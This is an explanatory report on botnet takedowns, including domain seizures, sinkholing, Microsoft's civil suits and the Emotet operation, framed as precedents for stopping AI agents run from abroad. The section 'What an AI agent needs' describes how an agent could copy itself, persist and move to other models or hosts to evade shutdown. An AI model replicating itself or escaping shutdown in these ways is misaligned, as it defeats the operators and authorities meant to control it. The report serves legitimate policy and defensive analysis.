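# Botnet takedowns and bulletproof hosting as precedents for stopping AI agents run from abroad

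## What a takedown cuts off, and what an AI agent runs on

A botnet is a set of hijacked computers or other devices that obey one operator's commands, usually without their owners' knowledge. The operator can have them send spam, steal passwords, install ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) or flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Many operators live where prosecution or extradition is unlikely (Wilde and Landi, 2024, *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*). So for about twenty years, companies, courts and police have gone after the network first and left any arrest for later. Their usual method is the takedown, a planned action that cuts the operator off from the machines, servers or names the network depends on.

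AI agents can pose the same problem. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, can normally stop it. If the agent does harm in one country while its operator is in another, somebody has to get it stopped, and a conviction three years later is too late for that. How much the botnet procedures would help depends on what an agent needs to keep running, and on whether those who supply it will comply with a foreign court's orders.

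### One infected computer

Suppose someone at a clinic in France opens an attachment that installs malware and adds the computer to a botnet. The computer's owner can clean it, but the botnet's operator then loses only one machine. Necurs, a botnet that spread spam and ransomware, infected more than nine million computers, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, so it would be hopeless to begin a takedown by having each owner clean their own machine.

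The malware next has to find its command server, the computer from which infected machines fetch their instructions. It usually carries the server's domain name rather than its numerical address, so that the operator can move the server without changing anything on the infected machines. The clinic's computer looks up the name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and gets an address back. Two kinds of company keep the directory's entries. A registry administers all the names under one ending, such as .com or .fr, while registrars sell individual names to customers and manage their records.

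A domain seizure transfers control over a domain name, usually through an order to the registry or registrar, either of which can change where the name leads. Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, identified more than 620,000 seized domains in six years of lookup and registration records and found two methods of seizure. In delisting, the registry or registrar puts the name on hold, and anyone who looks it up learns that it does not exist. In sinkholing, the name still works but leads to a server run by defenders, called a sinkhole. In one FBI case, the record for a malicious domain first pointed to a commercial company's name servers and later to the FBI's own. The infected machines had not changed and kept contacting the domain, but their connections now went to the FBI.

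A sinkhole gives infected machines no criminal orders, and it lets defenders count and locate the machines that contact it. Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet* describes how the foundation, which collects such data, passed the Necurs records to 107 national response teams in 136 countries so they could warn the machines' owners. Some sinkholes also imitate the command server so that the infected machine doesn't try another name.

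If nobody has touched the name, the clinic's computer reaches the command server and receives an order, such as to send ten thousand emails. The host, the company that rents out the server, can unplug it in the data centre so that the computer gets no answer. But the operator can rent a server somewhere else and point the same name at it, so this cut may last only an afternoon. If the host refuses to act, its upstream carrier, the larger network that connects it to the rest of the internet, can drop it. This disconnects all of the host's customers, including the honest ones. Network companies can also make narrower cuts. Against the botnet Trickbot, Microsoft had telecommunications providers around the world cut the links between the operators and the infected devices.

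None of this removes the malware, so the clinic's computer keeps trying to fetch commands, and the cutoff lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. Alowaisheq and colleagues found that more than 14% of the domains seized in the latest ten months of their data had already gone back on sale, and criminals bought some of them again. A group of defenders that had fought the Conficker worm let the domain registrations for its own sinkhole servers lapse, and whoever bought those names got the traffic of some 30,000 seized domains.

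### Backup domains and peer-to-peer control

A botnet with one domain name and one server is easy to take down, so many operators build in a domain generation algorithm. This short program turns a shared starting number and the date into a long list of meaningless domain names, which the infected machines try in turn. The operator computes the same list and needs to register only one name on it, as the *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) points out. *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) adds that operators register the name just before they need it, and that they can repeat the process if they lose a server.

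Defenders who take the malware apart can compute the list too, but they have to block all of it, because a single live name can be enough for the operator to regain control. Microsoft predicted and blocked more than six million future names for Necurs. The list for Avalanche, a criminal hosting network, had 800,000 names, according to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Improving the Workflow of Fighting Botnets* (2022). It helped that less than 1% of those names already had an owner.

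Who has to agree to the blocking depends on whether defenders want the domain names reserved or sinkholed. A registry can often reserve names, so that nobody can buy them, under its own terms of service and without a court order. To sinkhole them, the registry has to create the names and direct their traffic to a third party. This looks much like a legal seizure, and many registries insist on a court order first. Registries of general endings such as .com also need permission from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, before they register names themselves. Verisign, the American company that administers .com, says that for one botnet it coordinated with ICANN and several other registries and registrars, then registered the remaining names and began to sinkhole them in phases. This blocked only names under the endings Verisign runs. Each registry of a national ending follows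 its own country's law.

All this has to happen in secret, because an operator who learns that defenders have cracked the algorithm can change it. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network sees a conflict between this secrecy and the need to involve dozens of organisations. The need for secrecy explains why botnet cases often use ex parte orders, which a court grants after hearing only one side, so that the other gets no warning. It also explains why defenders often strike simultaneously, as police in several countries did against the botnet Emotet in 2021.

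Some botnets have no central server and use peer-to-peer control, in which infected machines pass commands among themselves. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) describes how this worked in GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole login details. Each infected machine kept a list of other infected machines and swapped entries with them. Some machines served as proxies, which distributed new commands and collected stolen data. A machine that could reach no peers, or got no update for a week, fell back on an algorithm that generated 1,000 domain names a week. Defenders had no central host to contact, and cutting the peer connections alone would have sent the machines to the generated domains. Defenders still sinkholed GameOver Zeus in 2014, so peer-to-peer control makes a takedown harder but not impossible.

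### What an AI agent needs

An agent needs six things to keep running, and most of them usually belong to somebody other than the operator.

- A model, nowadays mostly a large language model, which takes in what has happened so far and produces the next step.
- A computer that can run the model. For the strongest models this means specialised processors in a data centre.
- Software that breaks the goal into tasks, calls the tools and feeds the results back to the model. This can run on something much smaller.
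- Accounts and credentials, which let the agent into email, code repositories, rented servers and the model itself.
- A network connection.
- Money, or somebody else's account to charge.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes who controls each part of an AI agent running on rented infrastructure. The cloud company hosts the environment, the model provider controls the model, each tool has its own supplier, and the application's owner contributes code and data. The paper focuses on data protection, but this breakdown also helps identify which companies could switch an agent off.

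Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the test suite RepliBench for the UK's AI Security Institute, identified four things an agent would have to do to copy itself and survive without human help: obtain resources, copy the model's files out, get itself running on other computers, and stay there for long periods. A willing operator can do much of this for the agent.

Agents differ most in where the model runs. Some call a model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an agent can operate from an ordinary laptop with an internet connection. Every step requires a reply from the provider, so if the provider closes the account, the agent halts at its next step, whatever country the laptop is in. Other agents use a self-hosted model,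 whose files the operator holds and runs on computers it chooses. No provider can cut these agents off, but their operators have to supply far more computing power.

An agent that calls a provider's model therefore depends on an outside computer, much as the clinic's infected machine depends on its command server. But a company with an address, a legal department and terms of use runs the model, while a criminal controls the command server. Bollinger and colleagues call the few companies that serve frontier models the most reliable point at which outsiders could detect a runaway agent. They base this on the literature and 14 expert interviews, and as of June 2026 they knew of no confirmed incident to check it against. They also concede that outsiders can see less and less of an agent as it moves from the cloud to the operator's own machines.

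Relying on the provider has a second weakness. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the files distinguishing one agent from another in OpenClaw, a free software framework, come to about 50 kilobytes, compared with roughly a terabyte for the files of a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). At the slow home upload speed the post assumes, ten megabits a second, even a megabyte of agent files would take about a second to upload, while the terabyte would take more than nine days. Nine days is an extreme figure, since a data-centre connection or a smaller model would make the transfer much faster. Still, unplugging the server of an agent that calls a provider achieves little, because its operator can have it running elsewhere almost at once, whereas a large self-hosted model is harder to replace.

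An agent's small size also lets its operator keep its files and switch its model. If a provider blocks the agent, the operator may just move it to a competitor's model or to one that anyone can download, and the post predicts that more downloadable models will become good enough for long-running work. Cutting off the agent's money is also slow. Card companies can stop a card, but some hosts offer free servers, and cryptocurrency payments don't go through a card company. The post estimates that shutting down such an agent could be anything from simple to very difficult, which is vague but probably fair.

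### Why borders matter

A court can bind the people and companies within its reach, but a state's authority to carry out its orders, called enforcement jurisdiction, normally covers only its own territory unless another state consents. This is separate from whose law the operator has broken. An American judge may find that a man in another country has violated American law, but that finding does not allow American officers to seize his server from a data centre there.

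When a court's orders don't reach abroad, the official route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to gather evidence or take some other measure for it, usually under a treaty. Wilde and Landi report that even between treaty partners, arrest and extradition remain uncertain, with delays of months and sometimes years. Seizing a domain name abroad is subject to the same procedure, and a foreign registry may want a court in its own country to recognise the order before it acts. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network reports that names produced by a domain generation algorithm are typically used for a day to a week, so the botnet will have changed names many times before the request is completed. Some courts have responded by granting orders that let the parties add new names as they appear, without fresh proceedings, but these orders still bind only those within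 the court's jurisdiction.

Since late 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a judge issue one warrant for remote searches of many computers, either when technical means hide their location or when the victims are spread over at least five judicial districts. The rule does not settle which searches another state must accept, and much of that question remains open. Wilde and Landi find that states broadly agree both that an intrusion from abroad can violate their sovereignty and that there are often valid reasons for one.

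In practice, takedowns depend on where a botnet's infrastructure is located. The operator and the command server may be beyond a court's reach while the registry that administers the domain name is within it. An American court can take a .com name away from anyone in the world because Verisign, which runs the .com registry, is an American company.

So stopping an agent run from abroad depends heavily on who will help. The easiest case is a foreign operator who cooperates. A company whose agent has gone wrong will generally want to stop it, so the work is to find out who runs the agent and reach someone with the authority to switch it off, which can be done without involving a court.

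Other operators ignore every demand but depend on firms that cooperate, as in most botnet takedowns. The registry, host or carrier obeys an order or enforces its own terms of use. For an AI agent, the model provider is another such firm.

The hard case is an unwilling operator whose suppliers also refuse to cooperate. A bulletproof host is a hosting company that ignores or evades complaints and legal demands and sells this as a service. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), joint guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, mentions hosts that don't refuse openly but answer each takedown request with many demands for documents. Bulletproof hosts can also obtain a new network number, by which other networks identify them, in two to five business days and move their addresses over to it, so filters that rely on the old number stop working. But CISA also reports that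 these hosts increasingly resell capacity from legitimate providers, some of which do not know it, so a host that refuses every demand may depend on a provider that would comply.

An operator can also move from one of these cases to another, for instance by switching to a bulletproof host after an ordinary host removes it. The switch helps a botnet more than it helps an agent that calls a model provider, because the provider can still refuse to serve the agent. An operator who runs a self-hosted model on a bulletproof host no longer depends on an ordinary host or a model provider.

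## Microsoft's civil seizures, from Waledac to Amadey and StealC

In February 2010 Microsoft used an American court's authority over .com names against Waledac, a botnet that sent billions of spam messages from hundreds of thousands of infected computers. Microsoft did not know who ran Waledac, so it filed a civil suit against the unknown operators in a federal court in Virginia. The judge had Verisign disable 277 .com names before the operators had heard of the case. Waledac also used peer-to-peer control, so internet providers and security researchers helped block traffic between infected machines. Microsoft describes this as the first coordinated disruption led through a civil suit by its Digital Crimes Unit, the team behind these cases. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* puts the company's total since 2008 at around 40 cases.

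The case against Amadey and StealC, which became public on 24 June 2026, shows the current procedure from start to finish. Amadey is a loader, malware that infects a computer and downloads other malware for paying customers. StealC copies passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to a command server. Criminals can buy or rent both, and they often use Amadey to deliver StealC. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the web page that gives the defendants notice of the suit, lists the filings and orders by date.

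### A complaint against unnamed people

On 10 June Microsoft filed its complaint in the federal court in Miami against "John Does 1–5", the usual placeholder for defendants whose names are unknown. It asked the court to seal the case, which would keep the complaint and the list of targets out of the public record. It also asked for expedited discovery, which lets a plaintiff demand records from other companies before the defendants have appeared in court. Registrars, hosts and payment firms may hold the names behind an account, or at least an email address. Microsoft also filed its *Complaint* (2019) against Thallium, a North Korean espionage group, under seal and listed the defendants only as two John Does.

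Microsoft has to sue under a law that lets private companies sue, and it usually brings claims under several such laws at once. It has to show that the defendants injured Microsoft itself, and it cannot sue on behalf of everyone whose computer the malware infected.

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers, and it also allows civil suits by those who suffer enough loss from a break-in.
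- The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, covers malware and fake login pages that carry Microsoft's names and logos.
- Trespass to chattels is an old common-law claim for interfering with somebody's movable property, which in these cases means computers.
- The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO, is a law against organised crime that also allows civil suits.

According to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026), Microsoft pleaded all four, plus breach of contract, against an operation it calls Fox Tempest. Two of the defendants allegedly set up more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain certificates that make Windows trust a program, then sold the certificates to criminals who used them to disguise malware.

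Other companies can use the same procedure without a trademark claim. Google sued 25 unnamed operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York lists only computer fraud and racketeering claims. If a foreign AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company could probably plead computer fraud, but someone the agent had only defamed would need a different claim.

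In the Amadey case, the racketeering law RICO let Microsoft sue over Amadey and StealC together, though different criminals had developed them. In earlier cases, Microsoft had gone after each tool separately. Under RICO, a plaintiff who has lost business or property can sue the people who ran an "enterprise" through a pattern of listed crimes, along with anyone who conspired with them, even if each person did only part of the work. Microsoft's investigators used Copilot, its AI assistant, to analyze the malware's code and found that both tools relied on the same infrastructure. The lawyers then alleged a single conspiracy. The defendants include people who ran the two services and some of their customers, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026).

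The evidence for one conspiracy is weaker than the evidence that both tools were harmful. *Amadey and StealC*, by Bitsight, a security company that took part in the operation, gives four examples of server addresses that both tools used, all in the networks of known bulletproof hosts. But a customer who rents both tools can run them from one server without any contact between the two sellers. A conspiracy requires some kind of agreement, and Microsoft concedes that the people behind such tools may never interact directly. The customers who combined the tools are probably a better link between the services than the servers are. A defendant who appeared in court in Miami might have argued this, but Microsoft's list of filings up to 7 July includes none from a defendant.

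### The restraining order

A plaintiff who wants a court order without warning the defendants must satisfy Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Sworn statements must give specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the defendants could respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also certify any efforts to notify them, or explain why notice should not be required. This is easy to explain in a botnet case, because an operator with any warning would move the network.

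The judge then considers, as with any injunction, whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, whether that harm outweighs the burden on the defendants, and whether the order serves the public interest. The last two questions are easy when the burden falls only on people who steal passwords, but difficult when honest customers use the same domain or server.

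The Miami court issued its temporary restraining order on 11 June, one day after Microsoft filed. It also sealed the case that day, allowed the expedited discovery and let Microsoft serve the defendants electronically. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it. The court issued a modified order on 25 June, 14 days later, and replaced it with a preliminary injunction on 7 July.

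The defendants will probably ignore all of this, so the order depends on the companies that administer the domain names. Microsoft asked the Miami court to direct registries and registrars to transfer the domains to Microsoft or disable them, block any change without a court order, and preserve the content as evidence. In 2021, a court in Virginia issued an order against look-alike domains, which imitate real names by swapping in similar characters. It required registrars to put the domains on hold and prevent anyone from changing or transferring them until their registrations expired, according to JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021).

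Microsoft does not sue the registries and registrars, which have usually done nothing wrong. The court can still give them instructions under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other orders. The Supreme Court has read it to cover third parties who are in a position to help, provided the burden on them is reasonable.

Hosts can receive similar orders about servers. In 2011, Microsoft went further against Rustock, a botnet that sent more than 30 billion spam emails a day at its peak. With help from US Marshals, Microsoft seized the servers themselves at several hosting facilities. This preserved the evidence and prevented the operators from logging in and copying the command software to a new host.

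### What the June 2026 action cut

Microsoft's case was part of Operation Endgame, in which Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates action against malware services. Authorities from Germany, Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada acted together between 15 and 19 June, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). The Miami court file was still sealed that week. On 23 June, the day before the public announcement, Microsoft asked the court to unseal it.

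In the same action week, police also disrupted SocGholish, malware that spreads through hacked websites. The sites show visitors a fake browser update that gives criminals access to their computers if they install it. The police link SocGholish to Evil Corp, a Russian criminal group. Operation Endgame's joint release, *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, reports that the police took down 106 servers and domains and cleaned 14,971 websites, including those of restaurants and car repair shops.

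Europol counted 326 servers and 142 domains for the whole action. Some press reports applied those figures to Amadey and StealC alone, but Proofpoint, a security company that helped with StealC, counted 296 servers and 66 domains for those two. The remaining 30 servers and 76 domains add up to 106, the number the police had announced for SocGholish. Bitsight counted 182 server addresses and 47 domains. Their total of 229 fits the "over 200" in Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026), so Bitsight was probably counting Microsoft's part of the work. If so, Microsoft's case accounts for a little under two-thirds of the Amadey and StealC targets.

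Most of those 229 targets were IP addresses, so somebody had to go to the host or its carrier rather than a domain registry. Microsoft mentions court orders, domain seizures, notifications to providers, and registrations. Registering a domain does not require a judge's approval. Bitsight extracted the list of command domains from samples of the malware and bought some that the operators had never registered or had let lapse. Infected machines then reported to Bitsight. Proofpoint and IBM also found a vulnerability in the control panel that StealC's customers use, and LeMagIT's *Opération Endgame* reports that the police exploited it. Microsoft's account does not indicate that the Miami order covered that exploit.

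Cutting off the servers was more effective because both tools depend heavily on them. StealC first registers with its command server, and if that fails, it shuts down without stealing anything. Amadey does not install itself permanently until its server has acknowledged it. A copy of either tool is therefore close to harmless if it infects a machine after its server has gone. The action could not protect passwords that StealC had already sent, and investigators recovered 27 million stolen logins during it.

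It is less clear how many victims the action freed. Microsoft reported that it had identified more than 18,000 victim computers and cut the criminals' control of them, but it had linked the two tools to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May alone. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because StealC can delete itself once it has finished, and the computer then no longer needs freeing. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) used Dutch police data to count nearly 353,000 distinct computer names among StealC's victims between July 2025 and mid-June 2026. The useful measure for most of these people was a warning to change their passwords.

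The release's headline also describes €41 million in criminal cryptocurrency as "seized", but the text explains that investigators identified and flagged the assets. Flagging restricts their use without giving the police possession of them.

### From preliminary injunction to court monitor

Once the domains are under control, the case no longer needs to be secret, and the plaintiff has to notify the defendants. Nobody knows their street addresses, so courts let Microsoft use the email addresses behind the domain registrations and publish the papers online. The email address somebody used to rent a command server is often a better way to reach him than the invented name on the account. The Amadey-StealC page is part of this service. It includes a warning in capital letters that the five Does should read the documents carefully. If they don't answer within 21 days after service, the court may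 enter judgment against them by default.

Notice also allows the court to issue a preliminary injunction, which can stay in force until the case ends. In practice this order keeps the network's domains out of the operators' hands, since final judgment takes much longer. In the Necurs case, the court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2020 and made it permanent in September 2021, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021). In the Thallium case, Microsoft filed in December 2019, and a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment in November 2020. Nobody objected, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) adopted the recommendation and granted a permanent injunction.

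But an operator can buy a new domain in minutes, and the injunction may not list it. Three defendants in Vietnam, who had used bots to create hundreds of millions of fraudulent Microsoft accounts, reopened their marketplace under another name. Microsoft got a supplemental injunction and took that domain too, according to its law firm, Cahill (2024). This works against a marketplace that can't change domains every day because customers need to find it, but an espionage group doesn't depend on customers and can keep moving.

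For groups that work for states, Microsoft therefore asks the court to appoint a monitor. The judge sets criteria in advance for deciding whether a domain is part of the defendants' operation. When Microsoft finds a new domain that meets them, it takes its evidence to the monitor, who can approve the seizure without another full round of motions. Microsoft says this is now standard in its cases against groups from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

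Microsoft gives no figures for how quickly the monitors act or how many domains they have approved, but its case history shows that the work can go on for years. The monitor in its case against Strontium, a Russian group, served until March 2025, in a dispute that began in August 2016. The monitor for Nickel, a Chinese group, served until June 2025, three and a half years after Microsoft's action. A monitor makes each new seizure easier, but Strontium evidently still found it worthwhile to set up new domains.

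StealC came back as well. Bitsight had predicted in June that new servers would appear within weeks. Each customer installs his own control panel on his own server instead of relying on a central network run by the sellers, and LeMagIT reports that the security company ESET found 73 separate clusters of StealC activity. Bitsight had seen about 60 new builds of StealC in roughly 30 days, and the seller had sold the source code of an older version to five buyers at $3,000 each. So even a complete list of servers on 15 June would have been out of date by August.

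In November 2026, less than five months after the first action, European police took down more than 100 further StealC servers. German investigators traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine, a bulletproof host that the FBI had seized the month before, according to Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*. The police made no arrests. The people who sold and used StealC had remained free to rebuild it after the first action.

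### Where an American order stops

In the June action, the partners divided StealC's domains roughly by jurisdiction. Shadowserver reports that Microsoft's court orders and notices dealt mainly with the American ones, while Shadowserver and the Registrar of Last Resort, a non-profit registrar that takes in malicious domains, worked with police in other countries to seize and sinkhole the rest.

Microsoft's action against RedVDS shows that a company can reach infrastructure abroad through a foreign court, without asking a government for help. RedVDS rented disposable Windows computers to fraudsters for as little as $24 a month, and Microsoft estimated that its customers had compromised more than 191,000 organisations since September 2025. In January 2026 Microsoft obtained court orders in Florida and England. It needed the English order because a British provider hosted the infrastructure,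 according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. Microsoft used the orders to seize the two domains that hosted RedVDS's marketplace and customer portal. The English case was its first civil action of this kind outside the United States.

The details of the English case are not public. Walsh, Mercer and Bugg, lawyers at the London firm Stewarts, point out that the seizure notice on the RedVDS site refers to pirated copies of Windows Server. If that was the basis of the claim, Microsoft had its own complaint under English law against people who were using its software without paying for it, and did not need an English judge to enforce an American order or apply American racketeering law.

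This can be much faster than mutual legal assistance, because the company files when it is ready and no ministry has to forward anything. But the company has to start again in each country, with local lawyers, a claim that local law recognises and a court that grants urgent orders. It also needs to own intellectual property that the defendants have infringed. If an AI agent run from abroad stole a hospital's records, the hospital would have no copyright in the agent's software and would have to rely on whatever remedy the host's country gives victims of intrusion.

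TrickBot was harder to disrupt because its servers were spread over many countries and it had backups. The botnet began as banking malware and became a common way to deliver ransomware. In October 2020, Microsoft and FS-ISAC, a financial industry group, obtained an order from the federal court in Virginia that let them have American hosts disable server addresses. For the servers abroad, Microsoft relied on telecommunications providers and on foreign hosts that agreed to act. Microsoft had also claimed in the case that TrickBot's developers infringed its copyright by copying its code. It added this claim because many countries protect software copyright, and a host there may respond to such a complaint.

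Microsoft said it had identified 69 core TrickBot servers at the start and that 62 were out of action by 18 October. The other seven were mostly hijacked household and office devices such as routers, which no host could switch off. The operators tried to set up 59 new servers, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one, leaving eight of 128 running. But on 28 October American agencies warned hospitals of attacks in which criminals used TrickBot, among other malware, to prepare the way for ransomware.

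TrickBot continued to infect computers through 2021, and its operators shut down the servers themselves in early 2022. Microsoft credits the 2020 action with preventing ransomware attacks on American voting systems. The attacks did not happen, but it is hard to tell how much the court order contributed, because the US military's Cyber Command reportedly attacked the same botnet that autumn and nobody can show what the operators would otherwise have done on election day.

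Microsoft had more success abroad in 2013 against ZeroAccess, a botnet that made money from fake clicks on advertisements. Police in several European countries, including Germany, worked alongside the American suit. When the operators tried to bring the network back through new addresses, the police traced those too, and the operators gave up. Microsoft says they abandoned the botnet entirely, though researchers at Dell SecureWorks saw it active again in January 2015. The American court order was much like those in the other cases, but this time there were also police who could go to the hosts in Europe and who kept watching after the first day.

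### Nobody argues for the other side

In these cases, a private company secretly asks a judge for control of other people's domains, and the judge grants it after hearing only the company's evidence. The defendants almost never appear, even after the case becomes public. This is an uncomfortable use of a court, and it would be more so if the targets were less obviously criminal.

People affected by these orders have some protections. A restraining order expires quickly, and Rule 65 normally requires the plaintiff to put up security for the losses of anyone wrongly restrained. Defendants may ask the court to return their domains. Judges also do not always grant everything the plaintiff requests. In the Necurs case, the court granted the motion for default judgment and a permanent injunction only in part. But these protections mostly help people who know about the case and are willing to appear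 in court. Someone who merely shares a domain with a criminal may first learn of the order when their own website stops working.

Microsoft ran this risk in 2012 with 3322.org, a Chinese service that let customers create names under its domain. Criminals had set up more than 70,000 names there to spread malware, including the Nitol botnet. Microsoft sued and sent traffic for those names to sinkholes, which blocked 609 million connections in 16 days. The service's operator then settled and worked with China's national response team to keep the malicious names blocked. So an American lawsuit could get a foreign intermediary to cooperate, at least when the registry for its domain, here .org, was in the United States.

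In June 2014 Microsoft tried a similar method on No-IP, a service in Nevada. No-IP gives its customers a fixed name for an internet connection whose numerical address keeps changing, so they can reach a home server or security camera from elsewhere. Criminals used the service to control two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, which Microsoft had detected more than 7.4 million times in a year. Without No-IP's knowledge, Microsoft persuaded a federal court to give it authority over 23 of the company's domains. Microsoft planned to sinkhole the malicious names and let everyone else's traffic through.

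The traffic did not get through, and ordinary customers lost their connections, some for days. No-IP said millions of innocent users were affected. It also complained that Microsoft had never contacted it, saying its abuse staff would have removed the names on request. Microsoft blamed a technical error for the outage and expressed regret. It had argued to the court that No-IP had not done enough about abuse that security researchers had been reporting for some time.

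The two sides settled in July, less than two weeks after the seizure. Microsoft returned the domains and accepted that Vitalwerks, the company behind No-IP, had not knowingly helped spread the malware. Vitalwerks agreed to disable the malicious names. Microsoft's public history of its cases describes the 23 domains and the malware but does not name No-IP or mention the outage.

The objection is strong in this case. Secrecy made sense against the people who controlled the malware, but Microsoft had much less reason to keep its plans from No-IP, an American company that was subject to the same court and could tell one customer from another. The judge could have ordered No-IP to disable a list of names and keep the order secret until a set date, which is roughly how courts treat registries. Even if No-IP had been slow to act on abuse, that would have been a reason to give it a deadline. Instead,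 the order gave Microsoft 23 whole domains, which it then could not run properly.

Like No-IP, a model provider whose customer ran a harmful agent from abroad would have many honest customers and could close one account without affecting the others. An order naming that account would therefore do less damage than one taking over a domain or server that all customers use to reach the model. This objection to seizures is weaker for Waledac and Amadey, whose domains and servers apparently had few honest users, if any.

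Microsoft also has a programme, called Statutory Automated Disruption, that doesn't involve a judge. It uses the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law on online copyright, and similar laws elsewhere. Under the American law, a copyright holder can notify a host that a customer is infringing, and a host that removes the material promptly avoids liability. Microsoft has used the programme against servers that run cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals have adopted. It also uses what it learns from court cases, including Amadey and StealC, in the programme.

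Microsoft can send such notices to hosts in many countries on the day a new server appears, without drafting a complaint or asking a foreign court to recognise an order. The notices put pressure only on hosts that worry about liability, so a bulletproof host can ignore them. A customer who thinks a notice is wrong can object to the host, but only after the server has gone. Microsoft's public description does not give the number of notices or the rate of mistakes, so outsiders cannot judge how often the programme cuts off the wrong customer.

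## Emotet and Operation Endgame: police in many countries act on one day

Machines infected by the botnet Emotet reached its control servers by IP address, so seizing domain names would not have stopped it. The servers were in many countries, and the operators kept changing them. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of those servers and used them to take over the botnet. Three months later, a file they had sent to the infected machines switched Emotet off.

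### From a server in Brazil to eight countries

Emotet first appeared in 2014 as malware that stole online banking logins. Its operators later turned it into a loader for hire, like Amadey, which other criminals used to install malware such as TrickBot and the ransomware Ryuk. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), an automated system sent emails that looked like invoices, shipping notices or information about COVID-19, with a Word document attached or linked. If the reader opened the document and let it run macros (small programs stored inside the file), Emotet installed itself and could spread to other machines on the same network. Its code changed constantly, which made it harder for antivirus programs to recognise. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, about 200 new versions appeared every day in the summer of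 2019, up from 70 a day in 2018.

One early victim was a school district in North Carolina. In 2017 Emotet disabled its network for about two weeks and cost it more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The district called its local FBI office, which led to the American investigation.

The German investigation started with a badly secured server in Brazil, according to *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), an inside account by a prosecutor at ZIT, the cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt public prosecutor's office. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) learned of the server, which was distributing malware connected with Emotet. Anyone could read its log files, and they pointed to a machine in Germany. ZIT put that machine under surveillance, which produced no useful leads, but BKA analysts were also taking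 the malware apart, and their findings led to intercepts on many other servers.

The German inquiries began in the summer of 2018, according to Basic Tutorials, a German technology site. The Dutch police opened their own case in July 2019 after a warning from the Americans, and worked with security companies and with Cryptolaemus, a group of specialists who tracked Emotet. Britain's National Crime Agency spent nearly two years mapping the servers with its partners and led the financial inquiry, according to Wired-Gov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). The preparation took about two and a half years from the start of the German inquiries, or a year and a half from the start of the Dutch case.

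The EU agencies Eurojust and Europol coordinated the work. Eurojust, which helps prosecutors in different countries work together, held regular conferences with Europol and the police and prosecutors involved. There they could plan a common strategy and find out what each country's law allowed. Europol cannot seize a server or search a home itself, so an authority in the country concerned had to carry out each measure.

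Legal assistance is often slow because requests go to officials who have never heard of the case and may lack the power to act on them. ZIT avoided this by drafting its requests to the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania with colleagues in those countries. Formal requests could then produce results on an agreed day, but only after long preparation and with recipients who wanted the operation to succeed.

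### Why all the servers had to go at once

Emotet ran on several hundred servers arranged in tiers. Infected machines contacted the outer tier, which mainly relayed traffic to the tiers behind it, from which the operators controlled the botnet. Losing a few outer servers therefore did little to disrupt the operators. Other servers, typically ordinary websites that the operators had hacked without the owners' knowledge, distributed the malware to new victims.

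Infected machines also fetched regular updates, which could include new server addresses. If Dutch police had seized the servers in the Netherlands on Monday and Ukrainian police had waited until Thursday, the operators could have used the remaining servers to send every machine a new list of addresses. Vumetric's *International Action Targets Emotet Crimeware* (2021) reproduces a statement from the investigation explaining that police had to act simultaneously to dismantle the network and prevent its reconstruction.

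Police acted against Emotet on 26 January 2021. Pandemic restrictions kept most investigators at home, so small teams worked at Europol and Eurojust while the others joined by video. Authorities seized servers in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Lithuania and Ukraine. Data Center Knowledge's *Prolific Botnet Is Disrupted by Six-Nation Enforcement Team* also places some of the core infrastructure in Sweden, whose police assisted but were not among the eight main partners.

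The FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about over 45 compromised IP addresses on their networks. Its attachés abroad notified authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of others. The notices did not oblige foreign authorities to act. The operation probably did not depend on the notices, because the police already had access to the inner tiers.

### The police update

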